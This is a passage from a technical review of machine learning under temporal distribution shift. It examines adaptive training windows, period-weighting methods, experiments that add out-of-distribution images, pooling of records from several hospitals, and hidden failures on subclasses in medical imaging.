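3. If this gap is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a known upper limit on the sampling error of r examples, double r and go back to step 2.
4. If the gap is larger, or if there are fewer than 2r examples, stop and train on the last r.

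Doubling the window lowers the sampling error by a predictable amount. It also raises the drift error, but by no more than the true gap between the two windows, and both windows hold enough examples to estimate that gap. If the gap is small, the error bound for the longer window is at least as good as the bound for the shorter one. If the gap is large, at least one of the last 2r distributions differs from the current one by more than S(r), and every longer window also contains that distribution.

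For classification into two classes, step 2 reduces to ordinary training, even though there may be infinitely many rules. The algorithm takes the last 2r examples, reverses the labels of the newer half, and looks for the rule with the fewest mistakes. If nothing has changed, a rule that does well on the older half does equally badly on the reversed half, and no rule can beat 50% by more than chance allows. If the labels have reversed over time, reversing the newer ones makes the halves agree, and one rule may fit both. The gap grows with the best rule's accuracy on these relabelled examples.

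Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error of the resulting classifier is at most a constant times

min over r of [ √(V/r) + drift(r) + √(log(log(r + 1)/δ)/r) ]

Here drift(r) is the largest discrepancy between the current distribution and any of the last r distributions. The double logarithm appears because the drift is unknown, and it is tiny. When there has been no drift, the window grows to at least half of the data and the error is nearly that of an ordinary learner. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

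The constant factor can still matter in practice. Suppose again that Δ = 0.001, with drift always in the same direction and S(r) simplified to 1/√r. Ignoring chance variation, the gap between the last r and the last 2r examples is rΔ/2. At r = 256 the gap is 0.128, below the threshold of 0.25, so the window doubles. At r = 512 it is 0.256, above the threshold of 0.177, so the algorithm stops. It uses 512 examples when 63 would have been best, and the total error by the formula above is 0.56 instead of 0.19. The theorem guarantees only that the window scales correctly as Δ changes, so someone with a few hundred examples would probably do better to try several windows on held-out recent data.

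The guarantee also rests on assumptions. The examples must be independent of one another, which is doubtful for something like daily market data. The sampling error must shrink like 1/√r with constants that the user knows. And someone must be able to find the best rule in step 2, which is computationally hard for many kinds of model. (An approximate answer will do, at some cost in the guarantee.)

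*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) relaxes the requirement of known constants for the simpler task of estimating how often each of several outcomes currently occurs. For an online retailer's sales, the 2023 method would need the number of products in advance, and it would treat a shop that sells mostly ten of its 10,000 products as if all 10,000 sold equally well. The 2024 algorithm estimates the sampling error from the sales themselves, so new products can appear along the way.

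### Abrupt and gradual change

Rolling windows can also help evaluate existing models. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate a model's current error from recent batches of data. For every possible window, they compute the model's average loss and a margin for sampling error, then compare that average with the average for each shorter window. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins, they treat the excess as evidence of drift. They choose the window that minimizes the sum of its margin and its largest excess.

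Up to a logarithmic factor, the result is as good as the best window would have guaranteed to someone who knew the drift. Han and colleagues work this out for two patterns:

- After an abrupt change, suppose that the last K periods share one distribution, that they contain B examples, and that everything before was very different. The estimate is then off by about σ/√B + 1/B, where σ is the spread of the losses. Knowing the date of the change would not have improved on this by more than the logarithm.
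- Under gradual change of at most Δ per period, with one example in each, the error is of order Δ^(1/3), the best possible rate, although the method never receives Δ.

To choose among several models, they apply the same procedure to the difference in loss between two models at a time, in a knockout tournament. One test used 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months to compare two kinds of price model, each trained on five window lengths. The models chosen by the adaptive method had a mean squared error of 0.071 (on the logarithm of the price), compared with 0.069 for a fixed validation window of four months and 0.095 for one of 256 months, in effect the whole record. In another test, they estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, a share that drifted slowly. The best fixed validation window this time was 64 weeks, with an error of 0.0017,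 compared with 0.0024 for the adaptive method and 0.0067 for a one-week window.

The best window differs greatly between the two datasets, and the adaptive method comes reasonably close to the best result on both. However, a fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive method's scores of 0.071 and 0.0024, so the advantage of adapting is that nobody has to choose the window length in advance. The experiments also set one of the method's safety terms to zero, so they tested a looser version than the one in the theorem.

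### Weighting periods under random shifts

A window gives each training example either full weight or none. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the weight vary by period. Its method, RIDER, derives the best weights from a model of how the data distribution changes, to achieve low error in the next period, T + 1, from which no data exist yet.

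In the *random-shift model*, the distribution for every period is derived from one parent distribution. The model divides the space of possible examples into m cells that are equally likely under the parent. In each period, it multiplies each cell's probability by a random factor W with mean 1. For taxi data, a cell might contain short evening trips from one district that took about ten minutes. Because each cell is defined by both the input and the label, the random factors change P(x) and P(y|x) together. Factors for different cells are independent, but a cell's factor may be similar from one period to the next.

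The model is for the many small changes left over once someone has dealt with trends, seasons and known breaks. Jeong and colleagues concede that independence between cells is a strong assumption. It does give them something that the window results lack, an expression for the average error itself instead of an upper bound on it. If β_k is the weight on the period k steps before the target, and n_k is the number of examples in that period, the expected excess loss in large samples is proportional to

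E[(W_(T+1) − Σ_k β_k W_(T+1−k))²] + Σ_k β_k² m/n_k

The left-hand term, the distributional variation, is small when the weighted past data resemble the next period's data. The right-hand term, the sampling variation, is small when the weights are spread over many examples.

Suppose there are two past periods of equal size, and each cell's factor has a correlation of 0.8 with its value one period earlier and 0.64 with its value two periods earlier. With unlimited data in both periods, the newer one should get 90% of the weight. If m/n equals the variance of W, so that sampling matters as much as the shifts do, the best weight for the newer period drops to 57%. If m/n is ten times that variance, the best weight is 51%, which is almost the same as pooling the two periods.

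Three familiar habits turn out to be optimal under different conditions:

- *Equal pooling* is best when sampling variation dominates, because the periods are small or barely differ.
- *Heavy weight on the newest period* is best when the periods are large and each cell's factor follows a first-order autoregressive process, in which the next value depends on the past only through the current one. If φ is the correlation between successive periods, the newest gets φ + (1 − φ)/K and each of the other K − 1 periods gets (1 − φ)/K.
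- *Exponential down-weighting* is best when the periods are large and part of each shock fades at once while the rest lingers (an ARMA(1,1) process, in the language of time series). The newest period alone is then a noisy guide, and it pays to average several recent ones. With many periods, the weight on period k is (φ − θ)θ^(k−1) plus an equal share of (1 − φ)/(1 − θ), where θ is between 0 and φ and sets how fast the weights decay.

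For φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.6, the exponential part accounts for 75% of the weight, with 30% on the newest period, 18% on the one before and 11% on the one before that. The remaining 25% is spread evenly over the whole record. The even part is there because the model assumes that the shifts fluctuate around a fixed parent distribution, so very old data still carry information about the parent. In the window calculation, the distribution may move away and never return, so very old data should get no weight. I think the practical choice between a window and a long memory depends largely on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

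### RIDER on portraits, markets and taxi rides

For the yearbook portraits, Jeong and colleagues started from networks that other researchers had trained, by eleven different methods, to tell male from female portraits. They trained a small new network on the features from each one's last hidden layer, weighting the older and newer portraits by RIDER. The training portraits came from before 1970 and the test portraits from after. Accuracy rose for ten of the eleven methods, by 2.8 percentage points on average over all eleven:

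| Original training method | Accuracy before | Accuracy with RIDER |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 80.93% | 84.03% |
| A-GEM, which protects performance on stored old examples | 81.03% | 84.89% |
| EWC, which limits changes to parameters that mattered earlier | 77.54% | 83.13% |
| Plain fine-tuning on successive periods | 81.91% | 82.24% |
| GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-off group | 76.38% | 76.19% |

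Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs vary a lot. The standard deviation for pooled training was 3.5 points before RIDER, which is larger than the gain. The comparison also lacks a control that trains the same new network with equal weights, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the weighting.

The market test used 15 stock indices from 2005 to 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis. A linear model, refitted every week, predicted the next day's volatility. RIDER had a lower squared error than equal pooling over the past K weeks and equal weights on the last 10 weeks (p < 0.001 for both), but its error was not detectably different from that of exponential weights (p = 0.57). Jeong and colleagues take the similarity between their fitted weights and exponential ones as a sign that the random-shift model explains why exponential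 weighting works. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they required the weights to fall with age and capped the largest one by reference to exponential weights.

The taxi test used rides from the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021 to predict how long rides in Manhattan and Brooklyn would take in the second half of December 2022. Jeong and colleagues set the weights by comparing travel speeds in November 2022 with those in the three earlier Novembers. RIDER beat equal pooling, training on December 2021 alone, and a version of itself that compared trip distances instead of speeds (p < 0.00001 for all three). These p-values come from 100 repetitions that drew fresh samples from the same months, so they show that the result is stable for that December, but not that it would hold in another year.

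### When older data are closer to the present

In the taxi data, 2020 got a weight of zero most of the time, and 2019 got slightly more weight than 2021. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the pandemic explains this, since traffic in 2020 was unlike traffic in 2022 and the pandemic's effects had not quite gone by the end of 2021. The oldest year was the most useful, but a window of recent data could not have included it without also including 2020.

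Seasonal changes cause the same problem at regular intervals. Suppose a shop collects 100 examples a month, all Decembers are alike, and every other month is at a distance of 0.3 from December. At the end of December, a one-month window has a sampling error of 1/√100, or 0.1. Extending the window into November adds more drift error than it removes in sampling error, and a window of a whole year has a drift error of 0.275. The best window is therefore December alone, with an error of 0.1. Training on the last ten Decembers would reduce the error to 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

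The adaptive methods' guarantees still hold in this example, but they are relative to the best window, which is a poor standard here. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exploit seasons or trends. RIDER could in principle put a large weight on the period twelve months earlier, provided its weights are not forced to decrease with age, as they were in the market test.

A long window can also work better than the drift rate suggests when changes recur. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a case in which wrong labels alternate between two small regions of the input space. The distribution changes by Δ at practically every step, but no past distribution is more than Δ from the present one because the changes cancel out. A window based on the drift rate alone would guarantee an error of order Δ^(1/3), while the adaptive algorithm keeps extending its window and its error approaches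 order Δ. For Δ = 0.001, that is 0.1 compared with 0.001, ignoring constants.

### Why a window does not carry over to subclasses

Even an imperfect order greatly reduces the number of training sets to compare. With 20 periods there are only 20 windows, whereas 20 unordered groups can be combined in more than a million ways, any of which might be the best training set.

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proves that knowing how data sources rank by distance from the target can affect accuracy, not just computing time. It considers many sources that all share the same best rule, so label conflict plays no part. With the ranking, a simple procedure comes close to the best possible way of combining the sources. Without a ranking or some other information about the sources, no method can guarantee that error keeps falling as sources are added while the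 number of examples in each stays fixed. The exception is when labels contain little noise, since simply pooling all the data is then nearly optimal. Hanneke and Kpotufe give slow drift as an example of a setting where an approximate ranking is naturally available.

*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) shows that the impossibility persists however many examples each source has, so making the sources larger isn't always enough to tell which to trust. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every collection of sources, and its proof needs the number of sources to grow exponentially with the size of each. A class with ten subclasses and a thousand examples of each has far too few sources for that, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good method for an ordinary furniture dataset.

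Unlabelled subclasses are even harder to handle, because both theorems assume that each example's source is known. Suppose the doubling algorithm runs on the photographs of 900 office chairs and 100 stools in shuffled order, and the target has equal numbers of each. The last r and the last 2r photographs have the same expected mix, so the gap stays within sampling error and the window keeps doubling. The algorithm therefore trains on most of the photographs, in the original nine-to-one proportions. The test is working as designed, but it takes the end of the sequence as the target, and no part of a shuffled sequence resembles the half-and-half target more than any other part. If the collectors had photographed all the office chairs first and the stools last, the algorithm might well stop at the boundary and train on stools alone.

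A window can help with subclasses when their proportions change over time. In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) give the example of sorting animals into mammals and birds using a crude wing detector. If bats become more common among the mammals, the detector becomes less accurate, and an adaptive window can track the change even if nobody has labelled the bats. Their analysis depends only on how the detector's accuracy changes, so it covers concept drift as well as changes in the inputs. If the proportion of bats stayed constant, shortening the window would only leave fewer examples of each animal.

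## Experiments that add out-of-distribution images in known amounts

In the threshold model, adding the best number of OOD examples prevents only about one mistake in 12,000 predictions. De Silva and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks that classify images, where the changes in error are large enough to measure in percentage points. They kept a small target sample fixed, added more and more images from one OOD source, and measured the error on target images only.

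### Seven experiments with small target samples

The experiments used three networks. SmallConv has three convolution layers and about 120,000 parameters. WRN-10-2 and WRN-16-4 are wide residual networks, a common design for image recognition, with depths of 10 and 16. The images came from standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes), PACS and DomainNet (the same classes in several artistic styles), and CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 plus shrunken pictures from the larger ImageNet collection).

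| Experiment | Target task | OOD images | Network | Target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | ten digits, unrotated | digits rotated by 15° to 45° | SmallConv | 100 |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | bird or cat | birds and cats rotated by up to 135° | SmallConv, WRN-10-2 | 100 |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 | frog or horse | blurred frogs and horses | WRN-10-2 | 100 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | one of five pairs of classes | another of the five pairs | SmallConv, WRN-10-2 | 100 |
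| PACS | dog, elephant or horse, in photographs | the same animals in art, cartoons or sketches | WRN-16-4 | 30 |
| DomainNet | bird or plane, in photographs | birds and planes in another style | WRN-16-4 | 50 |
| CINIC-10 | ten classes, from CIFAR-10 | the same classes, from ImageNet | WRN-10-2 | 100 |

Each run drew the target images at random and then drew OOD samples of increasing size, each containing the one before. Class proportions stayed the same throughout. In the rotation and blur experiments, the OOD samples excluded altered copies of the chosen target images. The plotted errors are usually averages over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

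This design isolates the amount of OOD data fairly well, although the amount of training may also have varied. Most of the experiments use batches of 128 images, so one pass through a target sample of 100 takes a single update. With 2,000 OOD images added, a pass takes 17 updates. If the number of passes was the same in both cases, adding the first OOD images also increased the number of updates, which could account for some of the early fall in error. A control with a fixed number of updates would separate the effect of the OOD images from that of the extra training.

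### Rotated and blurred images

To imitate within-class variability, De Silva and colleagues altered images and kept their labels. As they added more slightly rotated or slightly blurred images to the training set, the error on unaltered images fell steadily. With larger rotations or heavy blur, the error first fell and then rose.

For birds and cats, WRN-10-2 had a higher error with 2,000 images rotated by 60° or 135° than with fewer of them. This result alone shows only that it is possible to add too many rotated images. SmallConv provides stronger evidence that they can do harm, because its error was higher with 5,000 images rotated by 135° than with none.

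A rotated bird is still a bird, so these experiments contain practically no label conflict. In the threshold model, the eventual rise in error came from a displaced boundary, so the model didn't show whether variety within a class can do harm when every label is correct. The rotation results suggest that it can, at least when target images are scarce. A sufficiently flexible network could learn birds at every angle, but with 100 unrotated images and 2,000 rotated ones, the unrotated images make up less than 5% of the average loss. Training therefore does little to make the network accurate on unrotated images beyond the 100 it has seen.

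### Other classes, styles and collections

De Silva and colleagues group the other four experiments under "category shifts and concept drifts". Split-CIFAR10 divides the ten classes into five tasks: airplane or automobile, bird or cat, deer or dog, frog or horse, and ship or truck. One task serves as the target and another supplies the OOD images, which gives 20 combinations. They ran all 20 and present three in their main text. In all three, the error falls and then rises with both SmallConv and WRN-10-2. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to one network, but three chosen examples don't show how common it is.

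With photographs as the target in PACS, only sketches produced a dip followed by a rise, although art and cartoons also look unlike photographs. The DomainNet results were similar, with the pattern appearing for some styles.

In CINIC-10, the error on CIFAR-10 images kept falling as ImageNet images were added to the training set, though more slowly than when the added images came from CIFAR-10. Of all the experiments, this one is probably the most like combining two ordinary photo collections.

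The results are plotted as curves, with no table of error rates, so the numbers here are approximate. In the conference slides of De Silva and colleagues, the error axis runs from about 8% to 20% for rotated digits and from about 48% to 60% for PACS. Guessing among three equally common animals gives an error of 67%, so the PACS networks had learned rather little from their 30 photographs, and their behaviour may not apply to a classifier that works well.

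### More target images

The dip in error depends on the size of the target sample much as the theory predicts. De Silva and colleagues varied the numbers of target and OOD images for digits rotated by 30° and for a harder DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal. With few target images per class, adding OOD images first lowered the error and then raised it. With more target images, the dip became shallower or disappeared, in which case adding OOD images could raise the error from the start.

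The number of target images needed for the dip to disappear depends on the task. For birds and cats, with ships and trucks as OOD data, the dip appeared with 50, 100 and 200 target images, but it was harder to see at 50 because the runs varied so much. In the 40-class task, with 200 photographs in total, two of the three OOD styles gave a non-monotonic error. The error in that task was about 85%, compared with 97.5% for guessing, and was averaged over only three runs.

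All of these target samples are very small for image classification. The results are most relevant to people who have a few dozen or a few hundred representative images and are considering adding a much larger, less suitable collection.

### What the experiments can show about drift

None of the OOD sources, such as sketches or the ImageNet images used with CIFAR-10, represents an earlier period of the target data. Each experiment also adds only one source, whereas an archive that covers decades contains many periods, with the recent ones usually closer to the target. The nearest real equivalent would be a shop that has 100 photographs of current laptops and starts adding photographs only from 1992.

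Split-CIFAR10 is an especially awkward substitute for concept drift. The network has only two outputs, so when birds and cats are the target and ships and trucks are the OOD data, one output might stand for "bird or ship" and the other for "cat or truck". One network can classify all four kinds of image correctly, so P(y|x) need not change for any of them, and this is not concept drift in the narrow sense. It is closer to an extreme form of within-class variability, in which each class has a subclass that never occurs in the target.

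A test of concept drift would have to change some labels. For example, the OOD sample could contain the same birds and cats as the target, with one recognisable kind of bird labelled "cat". In theory, the error on that kind should rise sharply once the old labels outnumber the new ones. None of the seven experiments tests this prediction. They show that images with correct labels can reduce accuracy if they look different enough from the target and greatly outnumber it, which is relevant to covariate drift.

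They also assume that the training set contains at least some target images, which may not be true when the target is future data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, used many of the same datasets and networks but tested on a distribution that was absent from training. For example, they trained on birds and cats at 0° and 60° and tested at angles from 30° to 150°. More training data steadily reduced the error at angles near those used in training, but at large angles the error was non-monotonic. For digits trained at 0° and 30°, the error fell at every test angle but levelled off at a higher value for larger angles.

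When Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained on two of the Split-CIFAR10 tasks and tested on another, more data hardly helped, because pictures of frogs or horses can't teach a model which output to use for a ship. The result is of little use for understanding drift, where the classes normally stay the same, but it shows how arbitrarily the classes are assigned to the shared outputs.

### Remedies when nobody knows which images are OOD

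De Silva and colleagues tried three common techniques on WRN-10-2, with 100 images of birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the OOD data:

- *Data augmentation* creates variants of the training images, here by random cropping and mirroring.
- *Pre-training* teaches the network on other data first. They used 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then trained only the last layer on the mixed set for 50 passes, and then the whole network for another 50.
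- *Hyperparameter tuning* searches for better training settings, such as the learning rate. They repeated the search for each number of OOD images.

Augmentation and pre-training lowered the error overall, but with all three techniques it still rose as the OOD share grew. The test conditions favoured two of the techniques. Pre-training used 14,000 labelled pictures of the same classes, which few people with only 100 suitable images would have. The tuning used a validation set of only target images, which someone who cannot recognise OOD images could not assemble. Failure under these conditions is fairly strong evidence against relying on the techniques, although it comes from a single pair of tasks.

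In practice the validation images would come from the same mixed pool as the training images, so tuning would favour settings that do well on that pool. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show how badly such a choice can go wrong in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, though their experiments use wrong labels instead of an added OOD source. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with many incorrect labels and a misleading association between region and label. Among networks that had memorised the incorrect labels, those with higher accuracy on data like the training set had lower accuracy on shifted data. Among networks that had not memorised all of them, the two accuracies rose together. Outdated labels are also incorrect, but they follow a pattern instead of being random, so the comparison with concept drift is only suggestive.

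### Weights and batch shares when the OOD images are known

If the OOD images are marked, training can minimise a weighted loss of the kind in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, where α is the weight on the target images' average loss. With 100 target and 2,000 OOD images, training on the pooled images is equivalent to setting α to 0.048. Setting α to ½ gives the two groups equal influence, so each target image counts as much as 20 OOD images.

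For PACS photographs and sketches, equal influence was enough to make the error fall as sketches were added, but the pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks also needed augmentation. So augmentation helps against the harm, but only when combined with knowledge of which images are OOD. De Silva and colleagues then searched for the best α at each OOD sample size, which lowered the error further in all three pairs they highlight.

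The best α was close to 1 but never 1, and De Silva and colleagues conclude that OOD images always bring some benefit, however marginal. But the search left 1 out of the candidate values, so the best α could not have been 1. Each search also started from the best α for the previous, smaller OOD sample, so α could not fall as more OOD images were added. Their finding that the best α increases with the OOD share is therefore partly a product of the search method. The error curves are better evidence because they show directly that the weighted networks avoid the harm.

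Weighting is complicated in practice because networks learn from one small batch at a time. A random batch of 128 drawn from 100 target and 2,000 OOD images contains about six target images, so with α close to 1, each update depends mostly on those six. De Silva and colleagues therefore fixed the share of target images in every batch at 50% or 75%. In a test with airplanes and automobiles as the target and ships and trucks as OOD data, fixing the share made little difference at α = ½ but lowered the error with the best α, and 75% worked best.

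The weights' effect is somewhat surprising, because a large network can fit every training image, target and OOD alike. If both average losses reach zero, their weighted sum is zero for every α, so the weights no longer affect which solution is best. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the weights still matter because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, never reaches zero. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Even at p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, so every image continues to influence training in proportion to its weight. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

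The remedy requires knowledge of which images are OOD and a held-out set of target images for choosing α. De Silva and colleagues accept that both are hard to obtain and call the method a proof of concept. Someone with only 100 target images would also have to decide how many to withhold from training.

### Larger models

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, ran an experiment much like the Split-CIFAR10 one. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks and found that adding all the images from the other four tasks could make a model perform worse than training on the target task alone.

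They also derive the best number of OOD examples for a wide class of statistical models, when the target sample is large and the two sources are not too far apart. The formula is the same as the threshold model's, but with d² replaced by the squared distance between the best parameters for the two sources, scaled by how precisely the data determine those parameters. Their training method estimates these distances for several sources and keeps adjusting how many examples to take from each.

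At a larger scale, adding all the images from other styles was much better than adding none. Zhang, Fu and colleagues used the full DomainNet, with 345 classes and about 587,000 images, and a vision transformer pretrained on a large part of ImageNet. With ten target images per class, accuracy averaged 16.7% with the target images alone, 54.3% with all the images from the other five styles added, and 55.8% with the amounts their method chose. On Office-Home, a smaller dataset of the same type, the figures were 45.2%, 77.2% and 78.2%.

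The gain of 38 percentage points from adding every style is clear. The additional 1.5 points from choosing the amounts are less certain, because the figures are the highest accuracies reached during training and don't include a measure of variation between runs. On DomainNet, the method also used 48% fewer images on average and took 35% less time than training on everything. These savings may matter more in practice than the extra accuracy.

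De Silva and colleagues had found harm from some of the same styles, but their network was much smaller, had no pre-training, and only had to tell birds from planes. A pre-trained network may already have features that suit both photographs and drawings, and a model with ten images for each of 345 classes can benefit far more from additional examples. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible for the conflicting results. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) chooses the weight of each source and the amount of data to use from it together, because methods that choose only weights usually assume that every available example goes into training.

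Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on language models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about 8 billion parameters each, on medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks. Each task had 1,000 examples, to which they added 9,000 from a general collection of questions with worked answers. Llama performed better with the added examples than with the domain examples alone, even when the 9,000 were chosen at random.

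Choosing the general examples carefully helped more. Wang and colleagues scored each general example by how similarly it and the domain examples would change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on the domain examples alone improved Llama's average result by 0.8 points and Qwen's by 0.9. Adding the highest-scoring general examples raised the gains to 8.7 and 5.1 points. Both models had already trained on enormous amounts of text, so "domain examples alone" describes only the final stage of their training. Because the number of added examples was fixed at 9,000, we also can't tell from this comparison whether performance would peak at a smaller number and then decline.

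### Adding another hospital's data

A single hospital may have too few patients to train a good model, so hospitals often have to decide whether to add data from another source. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this decision with patient records from 12 intensive-care hospitals. The task was to use data from a patient's first day to predict whether the patient would die. For each hospital, they took 1,500 of its records for training, added records from one other hospital, and tested on 400 records from the first hospital.

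They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. For a simple linear model, adding 1,500 records from hospital 443 to hospital 243's training data raised the AUC by 0.08, while adding the same records to hospital 420's lowered it by 0.01. At the mortality rates typical of these hospitals, 400 test records include only about 20 to 40 deaths, so a fall of 0.01 could easily be noise.

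The effect of adding three hospitals is clearer. For hospital 199, Shen and colleagues report these results with the linear model:

| Training records | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

Similarity was measured by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more confidently it did so, the less similar the hospitals. The classifier's score significantly predicted how well a model would transfer from one hospital to another, although the correlation was only −0.30, while differences in age, sex, race and mortality did not. Including deaths in the comparison barely changed the correlation. The type of model also mattered. For hospital 443, a small neural network improved slightly even when the added data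 came from the three least similar hospitals.

Adding correctly labelled chest X-rays from a second hospital can also do harm. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined four collections of X-rays in pairs, for nine diagnostic labels. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the condition, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%. The test images came from both hospitals, so the results don't measure the effect on one fixed target. If anything, this should have favoured adding the second hospital, because it was part of the test.

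Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so in the combined data the hospital becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Even when given only a square of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of the X-ray, a network could identify which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time. A model that uses the clue will tend to miss pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare and predict it too often where it is common. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

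Some of the harm may simply come from adding a collection with few cases, which could make a model less likely to diagnose the disease at all, even if it didn't use the hospital as a cue. The worst-group accuracies were very low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, so the models were missing most of the cases in some group. The harm also tended to be greater when the condition was rarer in the added collection.

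The obvious remedy is to remove images until the condition is equally common in both collections. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but the balanced pair outperformed a single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. A single hospital's archive could contain the same kind of shortcut if the hospital replaced its scanners while the disease was becoming more or less common. The image would then indicate roughly when it was taken, and an old association between scanner and disease could mislead a model used only on new patients.

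## Studies of real datasets by subclass

Pooling the records of two hospitals can hide a failure on some patients, and so can a single hospital's archive if one class in it covers several kinds of case. Suppose that a model recognises 96% of the examples in a subclass that makes up 95% of a class, and 60% of the examples in the remaining 5%. Its accuracy on the whole class is

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%

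The average accuracy of 94.2% is only 1.8 points below the 96% accuracy on the common subclass. Even if the model missed every member of the rare subclass, the average would be 91.2%. In a test set with 1,000 examples of the class, the model makes 38 mistakes on the common subclass and 20 on the rare one. Someone who looks through all 58 mistakes might notice the pattern, but the average doesn't reveal it. The rare subclass has only 50 test examples, so even someone who knew about it could measure the model's 60% accuracy on it only to within about 14 points.

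### Hidden stratification in X-rays

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its performance and the outcomes for patients. They describe three ways to look for such subsets:

- *Schema completion*: an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels them in the test set. This finds only the subclasses that the expert thought of.
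- *Error auditing*: an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less labour, but the expert may miss a rare subclass.
- *Algorithmic measurement*: a program groups the test examples, usually by clustering, and an expert examines the groups with high error rates. This works only if the features given to the program separate the subclasses.

Applying these methods to X-rays revealed performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subclasses. Two of the three results below are AUCs for ranking abnormal images above normal ones.

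| Task and measure | All cases | An easier subclass | A harder subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures, share detected | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90.0% |
| Abnormal bones and joints (the MURA dataset), AUC | 0.91 | With metal hardware: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung (the CXR14 dataset), AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a chest drain: 0.77 |

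The collapsed-lung result is the most worrying because the model did worst on patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. These untreated patients are in the most danger. A radiologist found the problem by auditing the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had one. If the training images had a similar mix and the model is meant for undiagnosed patients, most of the positive training examples are OOD, even if every label is correct.

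The hip-fracture evidence is more limited. The test set had 38 subtle fractures, so a detection rate of 90% means the model missed about four.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also applied *k-means*, a simple clustering method, to the networks' internal features. It worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. In MURA, the corresponding clusters had nearly the same proportions of metal hardware (29% and 26%) and degenerative disease (12% and 8%), so an expert would probably have learned little from examining them.

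### Why some subclasses fail

The subclasses on which models failed had one or more of four features: rarity, poor labels, subtle signs and misleading correlates. These features affect training in different ways and need different remedies.

Rarity matters because training on pooled data weights each subclass's mistakes by how common the subclass is. In the 95-to-5 example, one point of accuracy on the common subclass counts as much as 19 points on the rare one. But a rare subclass isn't always hard to learn. In MURA, images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases and were easy to recognise, while degenerative disease, the most common of the three labelled subclasses at 43%, had the worst results.

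*Poor labels* probably explain part of that. A radiologist who reviewed MURA cases found that only 60% of those with degenerative disease were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. Even a network that recognised degenerative disease perfectly would learn to give "abnormal" a probability of about 0.6 for these cases, because the other 40% are labelled "normal". As with outdated labels, collecting more images labelled in the same way would not help.

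*Subtle signs* change an image very little, so a network needs more examples to distinguish them from ordinary variation. Some cases may look just like healthy ones. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion, where breast tissue is pulled out of its normal shape, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

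*Misleading correlates* make part of a class too easy to classify. A network that detects chest drains already classifies most collapsed lungs correctly, so learning what the lung itself looks like improves the average loss only a little. Giving more weight during training to patients with collapsed lungs but no drain could counteract this, because the network can't rely on the drain to recognise them.

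### Training for the worst cluster

Sohoni and colleagues make a similar distinction between subclasses that are inherently hard because they resemble another class and subclasses that models classify poorly because they are rare. No method can remove the errors caused by resemblance, but subclass labels can help with those caused by rarity.

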